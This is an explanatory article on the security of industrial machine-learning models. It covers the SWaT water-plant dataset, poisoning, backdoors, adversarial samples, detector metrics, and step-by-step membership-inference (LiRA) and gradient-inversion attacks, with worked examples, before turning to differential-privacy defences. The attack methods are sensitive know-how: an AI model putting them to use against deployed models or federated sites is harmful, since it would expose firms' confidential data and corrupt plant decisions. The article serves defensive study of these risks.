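# Security of industrial AI models: training data, adversarial samples and smart terminals

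## Learned models in industry and the ways they are attacked

An industrial AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules, and that a company uses in design, production, inspection, maintenance or plant monitoring. Most are predictive models, which take in images or sensor readings and output a class, a number or an alarm. Generative systems are spreading, but predictive ones still dominate industrial use, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

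Such a model can fail in ways that ordinary software mostly doesn't. It can leak records from its training data, learn false patterns from corrupted records, or produce a wrong result from an input that someone has altered. A thief can also copy the model from the device that runs it. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a Chinese government policy, lists defences against these problems in a single clause.

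### From sensor reading to retrained model

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, includes a fictional case in which an operator wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. The data are sensor readings and maintenance records. Plants usually store the readings in a historian, an archive that also holds control commands.

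The remaining steps are much the same for any learned model. Engineers export historical data, remove obviously faulty records, and mark which periods ended in a failure. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs match the records as closely as possible. The engineers hold back part of the data to check the result and to choose a threshold, the score that triggers an alarm. Then they install the model where it will be used.

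A learned model may run in a cloud data centre, on an edge server (a computer in the plant near the machines) or on the end device itself. CISA groups the uses of AI by level in the plant's systems. Sensors and actuators at the bottom produce the data. Just above them, some modern programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that open valves and start pumps, already run small pre-trained models. Supervisory systems one level up use models to spot early signs of equipment trouble, and predictive maintenance usually draws on the historian database at site level. Large language models mostly run higher still, in the business network, and CISA and its partner agencies think they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. A smart terminal is an end device that runs a learned model itself, such as an inspection camera, headset, phone or robot.

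After a model is deployed, changes in the plant such as a new supplier, a replaced pump or a different product can give it data unlike anything in its training set, and its accuracy gradually falls. Engineers then retrain it on newer records from the same historian, so an attacker who falsifies today's readings may mislead the current model and also corrupt the next one.

### The water plant

The Secure Water Treatment plant, SWaT, is a small working plant in Singapore whose recorded data serve as a research benchmark. It was commissioned in March 2015 and produces about 19 litres a minute, according to *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a page by iTrust, the research centre that built it. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the plant fits in roughly 90 square metres. Water passes through six stages: intake into a raw-water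 tank, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, chlorine removal with ultraviolet lamps, reverse osmosis, and a final stage that stores the treated water and cleans the filters.

*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes a water treatment plant that ran continuously for 11 days, seven under normal operation and four under attack. The historian logged 51 sensors and actuators every second, for a total of 946,722 samples. Of the 36 attacks, 26 targeted a single point in a single stage. In one attack, the researchers shut off the pump that draws from the raw-water tank and held the reported water level at 700 mm for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. In another, they raised a tank's reported level to 1,100 mm, so the controller kept pumping while the real level fell below its low mark, which would eventually have damaged the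 pumps.

An anomaly detector for this plant learns normal behaviour from the attack-free days. It scores each window of readings by how poorly it matches that behaviour and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *PhaseNet++* (2026) sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, so if those data are normal and the future resembles them, about one normal window in a hundred will still trigger an alarm. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) instead picks the threshold that performs best on validation data containing labelled attacks. Few operators have a labelled collection of attacks on their own plant, which this method requires.

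SWaT is still "one of the most widely used" datasets in its field, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), so its quirks affect many published results. Sources disagree on how many attacks it contains. Goh and colleagues count 36, iTrust's dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, counts 41, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) gets 35 by joining consecutive attack samples into segments. The data also exists in several versions. For example, iTrust later released a copy of the normal week without its first 30 minutes, when the plant was emptying a tank. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) found that almost no paper using SWaT named its version.

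In a plant only a few metres across, the baselines of the chemical analysers drifted by as much as 18 standard deviations between recordings. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* excludes those channels from detector training. This removes a source of false alarms, but it also means the detector no longer monitors the chemistry.

### The camera and the shared failure predictor

Machine-vision inspection is another example. A camera above a conveyor photographs each part, and a model inside the camera labels it good or defective. Staff train the model on pictures they have sorted by hand. The images may show an unreleased product, the model takes months of work to build, and a supplier of bad parts would gain if the camera accepted them.

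The remaining example is a failure predictor that several factories train together. Machines rarely fail, so each firm may hold only a few failure records, as *Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (2026) points out, although each record contains a lot of sensor data. Pooling the records would help, but no firm wants to give its machines' operating history to a competitor.

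Federated learning is joint training in which each site keeps its data and sends only model updates. A central server sends the current model to every factory. Each factory trains it for a while on its own records and returns the changed parameters (or just the changes). The server averages what comes back, sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats. The common goal is to minimise

$$L(\Theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{N_k}{N}\,L_k(\Theta),$$

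where $\Theta$ stands for the shared parameters and $L_k$ measures the model's error on site $k$'s data. In the setting of *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026), $N_k$ is the number of machines or systems that site $k$ maintains and $N$ is the total, so a big fleet pulls the model harder than a small one.

The accuracy results for federated learning look good. In *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026) divided real tool-wear records among simulated clients. The federated models came close to the accuracy of centralised training and were clearly more accurate than models that each client trained alone. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern for separate chemical plants. It is less clear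 how far these results generalise, since *FedCMAPSS* (2026) finds that studies of component lifetime prediction are inconsistent in how they divide their data and run their tests. Federated learning keeps the raw records with each client, but Wang, Quevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Data Security and Privacy for AI-Enabled Smart Manufacturing*, warn that it remains open to attacks that recover private information from the model.

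### Aims, access and knowledge

An attacker may want to learn secrets, change decisions or stop the service, which Vassilev and colleagues call privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown. The secrets can be the training data or the model. CISA notes that pressures, temperatures and flow rates reveal what an organisation is doing, and that a model trained on these normally short-lived readings can retain them in statistical form. Changing a decision means getting the camera to pass a cracked part or the water plant's detector to raise no alarm. To stop the service, an attacker can corrupt the training data until the model is useless, or feed the deployed model inputs that take unusually long to process. Such inputs would disrupt a camera that has a fixed time to inspect each part.

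An attacker's options depend on access. Someone who can read the historian can copy the data without attacking the model; iTrust's recordings from December 2019 include malware that did this at SWaT. Write access to the historian gives an attacker control of training data. An attacker who controls a sensor, its cable or the network behind it can choose the deployed model's inputs, and for the inspection camera, controlling the part in front of the lens may be enough. Query access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs, is weaker but is enough for many attacks on privacy. Someone with physical possession of a smart terminal can open it, read its memory or measure its power use. In joint training, a dishonest factory can also send the server any update it likes.

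Attackers differ in what they know about a model as well as in their access to it. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but defend white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. That worst case may be realistic for smart terminals, because a black-box attacker who buys the same camera and manages to read the model out of it gains white-box knowledge.

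The table shows where in a model's life cycle the main attacks occur. The rows on training, altered inputs and queries follow Vassilev and colleagues. The row on the device is an addition to their scheme, because they leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity.

| Stage | Attack | Access required | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Copying stored records | Read access to the historian | Secrets |
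| Data collection, training | Poisoning: deliberate corruption of training data | Write access to the historian, or control of sensors or labels | Decisions, service |
| Training, then deployment | Backdoor: planted behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger | Influence on training, plus a way to present the trigger later | Decisions |
| Joint training | Poisoned model updates | Membership of the federation | Decisions, service |
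| Joint training | Inferring a site's data from its updates | A view of the updates or the shared model | Secrets |
| Deployment | Adversarial sample: an input altered so that the model misjudges it | Control of a sensor or of the object it observes | Decisions |
| Deployment | Membership inference (was this record in the training data?), data reconstruction, model extraction | Queries | Secrets |
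| Deployment | Inputs that slow the model down | Queries | Service |
| Deployment on a device | Reading out or replacing the model; side channels, i.e. leaks through power use, emissions, timing or memory access | Possession of the device, or software running on it | Secrets, decisions |
| Retraining | Poisoning through new readings | Control of sensors or the historian | Decisions, service |

Backdoor attacks are unusual because the attacker has to both influence training and present the trigger to the finished model. A corrupt parts supplier could do both if the factory keeps photographs of delivered parts for the next training run.

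### Counting alarms

Nearly every claim about a detector rests on four counts. The *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* benchmark pool has 54,621 attack samples and 395,298 normal ones. Suppose an imaginary detector flags 80% of the attack samples and 1% of the normal ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack samples | 43,697 | 10,924 | 54,621 |
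| Normal samples | 3,953 | 391,345 | 395,298 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80%. (It also goes by "true-positive rate" and "recall".) The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 43,697 out of 47,650, or 92%. F1 combines precision and detection rate in their harmonic mean,

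$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{detection rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{detection rate}},$$

which comes to about 0.85.

AUC, the area under the curve, is measured by plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUC is a fair way to compare scoring methods, but an operator has to run the detector at one threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rate a control room will tolerate.

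F1 has a different weakness because it depends on how common attacks are in the data. Attacks make up 12% of that pool, presumably a larger share than in a real plant. If only one sample in a thousand were an attack, the same detector's precision would fall to about 7% and its F1 to 0.14, even with its detection rate and false-positive rate unchanged. On a day with no attacks, a 1% false-positive rate on readings taken every second produces 864 false flags. CISA accordingly tells operators to weigh the false positives they expect against the base rate of true positives.

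Detection rates also depend on what counts as a detection. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* mentions a single SWaT disruption that lasted ten hours. If the 54,621 attack samples are one second apart, like the historian's records, that event accounts for about two thirds of them, and a detector that caught only that event would still have a detection rate near 66%. Some studies use point adjustment, which counts a whole attack segment as detected if the detector flags any moment in it. *PhaseNet++* does not use it, so its scores are not comparable with those of papers that do.

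### What a plant changes

Much of this would apply to a spam filter. But plant data obey physics. For a tank with floor area $A$ and water level $h$,

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt}=q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}},$$

so a level that sits at 700 mm while the flow meter shows water coming in and the outlet pump is off cannot be right. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to falsify several readings consistently. Such checks need a suitable process, though: *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* uses a testbed with thermal loops as a negative control because linear mass balances don't hold there. The same regularities also help spies. Wang and colleagues observe that protecting one measurement achieves little if an adversary can work it out from the correlated ones.

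Industrial equipment also stays in service for a long time. Rockwell Automation, which sells control systems, says plant systems typically last 15 to 20 years or more and are updated infrequently, on a careful schedule, while office IT typically lasts three to five years. A camera installed on a production line this year may still be in use when attacks that nobody has thought of yet have become routine. Many older machines also lack standard data formats and the computing power to run or protect a model.

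A model that helps control an industrial process must also produce its output before the process moves on, and any defence has to fit into the same interval. This rules out some otherwise attractive protections for now. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, needs more resources than field sensors have, according to Wang and colleagues.

A missed attack can drain a tank and wreck a pump, but false alarms also do harm. They can stop production unnecessarily or cause a healthy generator to be replaced early, and CISA adds that a stream of them tires and distracts operators until they make mistakes of their own. According to Wang and colleagues, systems that combine noisy data from many sources widen their detection thresholds to keep false alarms down, which lets a patient attacker poison the data while staying within the wider margin.

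## What a trained model reveals about its training data

Training fits a model's parameters to a specific set of records, so both the parameters and the model's outputs depend on what those records contain. Attackers exploit this dependence in four ways.

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record, such as a gearbox's vibration log, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Extraction recovers the content itself by querying the finished model. It mainly concerns language models, which sometimes continue a passage from their training text word for word. Gradient inversion happens during joint training, when someone with access to a site's update works backwards to the records behind it. Property inference reveals a fact about the whole dataset, such as how much of it comes from night shifts, without recovering any single record. *Membership Inference Attacks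 From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on bitcoin logs, from which an attacker could tell whether the machines that wrote the logs had patches against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws.

Copying the model off a device is a separate theft, though a thief who manages it can then query the copy without limit.

Auditors mostly use membership inference because it is the simplest attack to run, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes it as the most general form of data leakage. An attacker who can recover a record word for word can normally also tell that it was in the training data. Experiments on language models show that an attacker who can tell a record was in the training data can't always recover it.

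### Testing whether a record was in the training data

The simplest test uses the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues tried this test on an image classifier, using an even mix of training images and other images, and it was right about 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be training images. Some images are so easy that a good model has a low loss on them whether or not they were in its training data.

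Average accuracy hides this problem. Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does real harm. They therefore judge an attack by its detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, where a false positive is a non-member mistaken for a member.

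Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, corrects for how easy each record is. It works like this:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and draws many random subsets from it.
2. On each subset the attacker trains a shadow model, an imitation of the target. Half of the subsets include the record in question and half leave it out.
3. The attacker queries every shadow model with the record, notes the confidence $p$ that it assigns to the correct answer, and converts it to a score $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
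4. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
5. The attacker queries the target model with the same record and computes how much more likely its score is under the first curve than under the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(s\mid \mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{p(s\mid \mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

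6. If $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was a member.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test on the same score finds more members at the same false-positive rate, provided the two curves are right. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets, and each of the small image models took only six minutes to train. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in one image dataset and 27.6% in another, while the plain loss test found practically none in either.

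A worked example shows how much depends on the distance between the curves. Suppose the scores have variance 1 and centre on 0 for non-members and 2 for members. Then

$$\Lambda(s)=\frac{e^{-(s-2)^2/2}}{e^{-s^2/2}}=e^{2s-2},$$

which rises with $s$, so a threshold on $\Lambda$ amounts to a threshold on $s$. Only 1% of non-members score above 2.33, and an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold there. A member scores above it with probability $1-\Phi(2.33-2)\approx 0.37$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker finds about 37% of members. If the members' scores centre on 0.5 instead, the probability is $1-\Phi(2.33-0.5)\approx 0.03$.

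| Centre of members' scores | Members found at 1% false positives | AUC | Precision if half the candidates are members | Precision if 1 in 100 is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 0.92 | 97% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.64 | 77% | 3% |

Despite an AUC of 0.64, the attack finds only about two percentage points more members than random selection, which would find 1% of them at the same false-positive rate. The precision columns also matter, because most published tests assume that half the candidates are members. An attacker searching thousands of logs faces conditions much closer to those in the last column.

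### How careful training weakens the test

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier evaluations overstated LiRA's effectiveness because they tested it on overconfident models. They retrained image classifiers with ordinary measures against overfitting: more random alteration of the training images, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and stronger weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, LiRA's detection rate at 0.1% false positives fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. It fell to 0.5% when they also started from a model pre-trained on a large general image collection. With these changes, accuracy on new images also improved, from 93.6% to 97.0%.

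Jebreel and Sánchez also make their attacker more realistic by setting the threshold from the shadow models. Earlier evaluations set it using the target model's own members, which a real attacker doesn't know. When 1 candidate in 100 was a member, an average of 67% of the attack's claims of membership were correct for the better-regularised CIFAR-10 models, though this varied widely between models. That is weak proof about any single record, but it raises the probability of membership from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 3, which may be enough for a competitor who only wants to know where to look next.

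Some models leak little about their training data even without defenses. A membership inference attack on an undefended traffic-sign classifier identified 0.27% of its training examples at a 0.1% false-positive rate. An inspection camera that photographs the same few parts under fixed lighting may be closer to this case than to CIFAR-10, but this is a guess until someone tests one.

For a plant, the most practical finding is that the ratio of test loss to training loss can serve as a warning sign without anyone running an attack. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, this ratio closely tracked LiRA's success. It was 71 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and below 2 for both improved versions. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, since the ordinary model scored 99.9% on its training images and still reached 93.6% on new ones. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the set of records LiRA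 flags at very strict thresholds changes a lot between training runs, so a single audit is a poor way to choose which records to protect.

### Evidence that adds up across readings

Industrial data mostly consists of long series of readings, and an attacker can combine evidence from many stretches of the same series. In the example above, suppose the attacker has $n$ independent records from one source, each with the weak separation of 0.5. Adding their log-likelihood ratios gives a test with a separation of $0.5\sqrt{n}$. With 16 records, the separation is 2 and the attacker finds 37% of members. With 64 records, it is 4 and the attacker finds 95%.

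*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on forecasting models. One dataset holds electricity use from 370 Portuguese customers, and the other holds hospital recordings of brain activity. The paper calls the electricity customers households, but it excluded any whose average use was below 200 kW by its figures, so the rest look more like businesses. Each model was trained on data from 20 customers or 20 patients. The electricity models learned to predict the next 20 hours from the previous 100, and each customer's series supplied 14,881 overlapping windows.

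Attacks on a customer's or patient's data as a whole often achieved perfect detection, even though training had stopped early to limit overfitting. Brain recordings were easier to recognise than electricity use, which Johansson and colleagues attribute partly to customers' similar daily routines. Attacks also worked better when the model forecast further ahead and when fewer people contributed data.

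These results call for some caution. Consecutive windows share all but one time step, so 14,881 of them provide far less evidence than 14,881 independent records would. The attacker in these tests had every window from the targeted customer and, in the strongest setting, trained shadow models on the same group of people. Five runs with 20 non-members each allow at most 100 false positives, so a perfect score is possible even if the actual false-positive rate is 1% or 2%. But the number of contributors is realistic for industry. A joint model trained by six suppliers has fewer contributors than the models tested here, and each supplier may provide years of readings.

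Johansson and colleagues describe membership inference on forecasting models as largely unexplored. An earlier attack, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024), is motivated by healthcare and finance. Of the data used in these experiments, electricity use is the closest to plant data. It has daily cycles like a factory's readings, but none of the set-points, valve positions and linked physical measurements found in a process historian.

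### Memorised text in language models

A company that trains a language model on maintenance notes, operating manuals or fault reports might worry that a contractor's employee could extract the text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough membership test on language models so far. Hayes and colleagues used web text to train more than 4,000 models built like GPT-2, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They attacked these models with LiRA, using 128 shadow models each time.

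Under normal training conditions, with one pass through the data and a dataset sized to suit the model, AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model. It peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest. Passages were often easier to identify if they were longer or came late in training. These results are a weak basis for predictions about the language models that companies now deploy, because even the largest model tested is small by comparison and the results don't follow a steady trend with size.

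Hayes and colleagues then tested whether an attacker can extract a passage once a membership test has identified it. They took the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the training passage that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

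An attacker can test whether a passage was in the training data if training made the whole passage slightly more probable, but can extract it only if the model gets every token right. A model that gives each correct token an 80% chance will produce a particular run of 50 tokens with probability $0.8^{50}$, or about once in 70,000 attempts. A company therefore can't use membership scores from an audit to identify which of its documents are at risk of extraction, and has to test for that separately.

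Most firms would fine-tune an existing language model instead of training one from scratch, and the evidence on whether this makes attacks easier is mixed. Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small dataset, and Hayes and colleagues found that repetition helps the attacker. When they trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. With another model, it rose from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes. But Jebreel and Sánchez cite earlier work in which attacks on fine-tuned language models such as BERT had a reduced advantage, especially at low false-positive rates. Neither finding measures extraction from a fine-tuned model, so a plant that fine-tunes on confidential notes should try to extract passages from its own model before giving anyone access.

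### Reading records out of a model update

In federated learning, sites send updates computed from gradients. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. In a simple model, the gradient can be enough to recover the input completely.

Take a single linear layer with one output, $\hat{y}=w\cdot x+b$, and the squared error $L=(\hat{y}-y)^2$. For one record, the gradients are

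$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=2(\hat{y}-y),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=2(\hat{y}-y)\,x.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $x$ exactly, unless the prediction was perfect and both are zero. The server knows $w$ and $b$, so it can then compute $\hat{y}$ and the correct answer $y$. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding result for a layer with several outputs.

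Suppose a site's record consists of a tank level of 0.7, a flow of 0.2 (both scaled to between 0 and 1) and a running pump, coded as 1. If the gradient for the bias $b$ is 0.5, the gradients for the three weights are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.50. Dividing each weight's gradient by 0.5 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 1, which is the original record.

A larger batch spoils this, because the site averages the gradients of several records before sending them. The same division now gives a weighted mix,

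$$\frac{\sum_k e_k x_k}{\sum_k e_k},\qquad e_k=\hat{y}_k-y_k.$$

If there is a second record with level 0.4, flow 0.6, the pump off and a fifth of the first record's error, the division returns 0.65 for level, 0.27 for flow and 0.83 for the pump. A pump is either on or off, so 0.83 cannot be a real reading. Countless other pairs of records would give the same three numbers. Layers with more outputs give the attacker more equations, but every extra record adds unknowns.

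Training for more local steps also makes the data harder to recover. A site that takes several steps before reporting sends the sum of gradients taken at different parameter values, and the server has only the first and last of those values. To test a guess about the data, the server has to replay the site's whole training run, including the order of the batches. But extra steps alone don't always prevent recovery. If the site has only one record, every step moves the linear layer's weights by a multiple of the same $x$, so the division still recovers $x$.

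In deeper networks, the attacker usually has to search for the training data. The attacker starts with invented data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the real one. Meijer and colleagues guided this search with assumptions about electricity data: values repeat from day to day, follow a rough trend, and stay within bounds that the attacker learns from similar data. They measured errors on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. With one record per batch, they recovered a day of quarter-hourly readings almost exactly from a plain fully connected network.

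A convolutional network with dropout was harder to invert. Without the hints, the error in the recovered input was 0.08 with one record per batch, 0.47 with two and 0.55 with four. The hints reduced the four-record error to about 0.12, although that is the best result from several settings. Regular plant data would provide similar hints, so a slightly larger batch may protect it less than in the test without hints. A fully recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one reading to the next, resisted the attack better, revealing little beyond the trend.

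These conditions still favour an attacker. Each site took a single training step, on at most four records even in the batch tests, and sent the result to a server that had similar data of its own. Johansson and colleagues used batches of 1,024 to train ordinary forecasting models on some of the same electricity data. The danger is most immediate for a federation whose sites report after every small batch. The experiments don't show whether the data is safe when sites train on thousands of records between reports.

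### Records and patterns in industrial data

Wang and colleagues list device status and configurations among the information that manufacturing data can expose. How a company should protect it depends on whether it appears in one record or in a pattern across many.

Suppliers might train a defect model together with a manufacturer, and a rival might want to know whether a certain supplier takes part. To find out, the rival would have to detect a whole group of records from one source. One photograph of one part would be almost no help, but the evidence adds up over hundreds of photographs, as it did over the electricity customers' windows. The rival would also need suitable data. Johansson and colleagues assume that the attacker holds actual training records, and contrast this with a setting in which the attacker has only other data from the same source. A rival who buys the same parts would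 be in the second position. The companies would have to limit what each supplier's entire contribution can reveal, because limiting what one record can reveal would not be enough.

A membership test checks whether a given record, such as one machine's failure log, was in the training data. For medical data, membership alone can be damaging, since taking part in a study of a disease suggests that a person has it. But anyone who can run the test on a failure log already has the log. The test could confirm that a leaked log is genuine, but gradient inversion is a greater risk to the owner, as is extraction if the log is text. Carlini and colleagues note that outliers have an outsized effect on a trained model, so a log of an unusual breakdown may be much more exposed than average figures indicate. A site with only three failures also can't hide them in a large batch of other failures.

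A process recipe is usually a pattern repeated across many records. A plant that bakes a coating at the same temperature for the same time every day records those set-points, the target values that operators give to controllers, in its historian thousands of times. An anomaly detector has to learn them to do its job, so someone with query access could send it readings at various temperatures and see which ones it scores as most normal. This follows from how such detectors work, not from an experiment on a real recipe. It also implies that measures that weaken membership inference would do little to protect the recipe. Dropout and early stopping reduce how closely a model fits individual records, and differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, but all three still allow a model to learn what the records have in common.

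Wang and colleagues describe synthetic datasets as a way for manufacturers to share data, because these datasets preserve overall patterns while omitting specific operational details. That suits the failure log, but the coating plant's trade secret is the overall pattern, so a faithful synthetic dataset would reveal it. If the plant tries a new temperature on a single batch, protection for individual records can cover that trial, but it no longer helps once the new temperature becomes part of the standard recipe.

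## Protecting training data with differential privacy and secure aggregation

Dropout, early stopping and larger batches make a model leak less, but they don't limit what an untried attack might find. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can change what a training procedure outputs, and this limit holds against every attacker. Sites that train a model jointly may well need both differential privacy and secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of their updates without seeing any single update.

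### The definition and what it allows an attacker

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record, say a gearbox's failure log that is in $D$ and missing from $D'$. A randomised training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$P[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

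A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for outcomes where the limit fails.

The step from here to membership inference is short. Let $S$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the log was in the training data. The left-hand probability is then the attacker's detection rate and the right-hand one is the false-positive rate, so

$$\text{detection rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta.$$

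Swapping $D$ and $D'$ gives a second limit, which matters when $\varepsilon$ is large. If $\delta$ is negligible, the attacker must miss at least a share $e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{false-positive rate})$ of the members. The table uses the tighter of the two limits. Its last column uses a formula from *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024), under which no attack's accuracy can exceed $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$ when half the candidates are members.

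| $\varepsilon$ | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest accuracy if half the candidates are members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker who starts out 1% sure that a log was in the training data can become at most about 2.7% sure, but at $\varepsilon=8$ the guarantee allows the attacker to become almost certain. The limit also applies to anything later computed from the model, so unlimited queries don't weaken it.

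### Clipping, noise and accounting

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* set out the usual way to train a neural network under such a guarantee, in 2016. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute each record's gradient separately.
2. Clip each gradient $g_i$, i.e. shorten it to length $C$ if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise in proportion to $C$, and divide by the batch size.
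4. Update the parameters with the result, and add the step's privacy loss to a running total.

In the notation of *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), slightly rearranged, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\min\left\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\}+Z\right),\qquad Z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $B$ the batch and $\sigma$ the noise multiplier.

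The earlier record, with tank level 0.7, flow 0.2 and a running pump, had gradients of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.50 for the three weights and 0.50 for the bias, which make a vector of length 0.80. Clipping to $C=0.4$ roughly halves all four numbers. Dividing by the bias gradient still returns 0.7, 0.2 and 1, because clipping scales every number by the same factor. Adding noise hides these values. If $\sigma=1$ and the four random draws happen to be 0.31, −0.45, 0.12 and −0.20, the same division returns a level of 9.4, a flow of −7.8 and a pump state of 7.2. Clipping matters because it limits how much any record can contribute, so a known amount of noise is enough to hide that contribution.

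The clipping bound $C$ is hard to choose. If it is too high, the noise can overwhelm the signal, and if it is too low, clipping shortens most gradients, as *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) explains. In a plant, the longest gradients probably come from rare faults, since the model is most wrong about those. A low bound would then reduce the influence of the records that maintenance engineers care about most. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns more generally that differentially private training can amplify existing biases.

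The total privacy loss can depend heavily on how it is added up across training rounds. In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) train a fault classifier across several client sites for an equipment manufacturer that services them all, adding noise to each site's update. One set of experiments used 50 rounds with $\varepsilon=0.5$ per round. Simple addition would give a total of 25, but their tighter method, the moments accountant, gives about 3.7 because most of the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. At a 1% false-positive rate, a single round allows a detection rate of up to 1.6%, while the whole training run, with a total of 3.7, allows up to about 40%.

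### Why real attacks fall short of the limit

The definition assumes an attacker who knows every record except the one in question, and it must hold even for the dataset in which that record stands out most. Real attackers rarely have either advantage. Lowy and colleagues model a weaker attacker who knows only a pool of candidate records, a random half of which became the training data. They simulated a simple private selection method and found that, for some populations, the $\varepsilon$ that describes this attacker's success was 75 times smaller than the formal one. In that case, a formal value of 7.5 is equivalent to 0.1 against this attacker, who is right at most 52.5% of the time. They conclude that a large $\varepsilon$ can be good enough in practice, which would explain why companies deploy systems with values of 7 or more. However, the gap between the two values shrank as the simulated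 data became more spread out and contained more outliers. Industrial data can also contain outliers, such as the log of an unusual breakdown.

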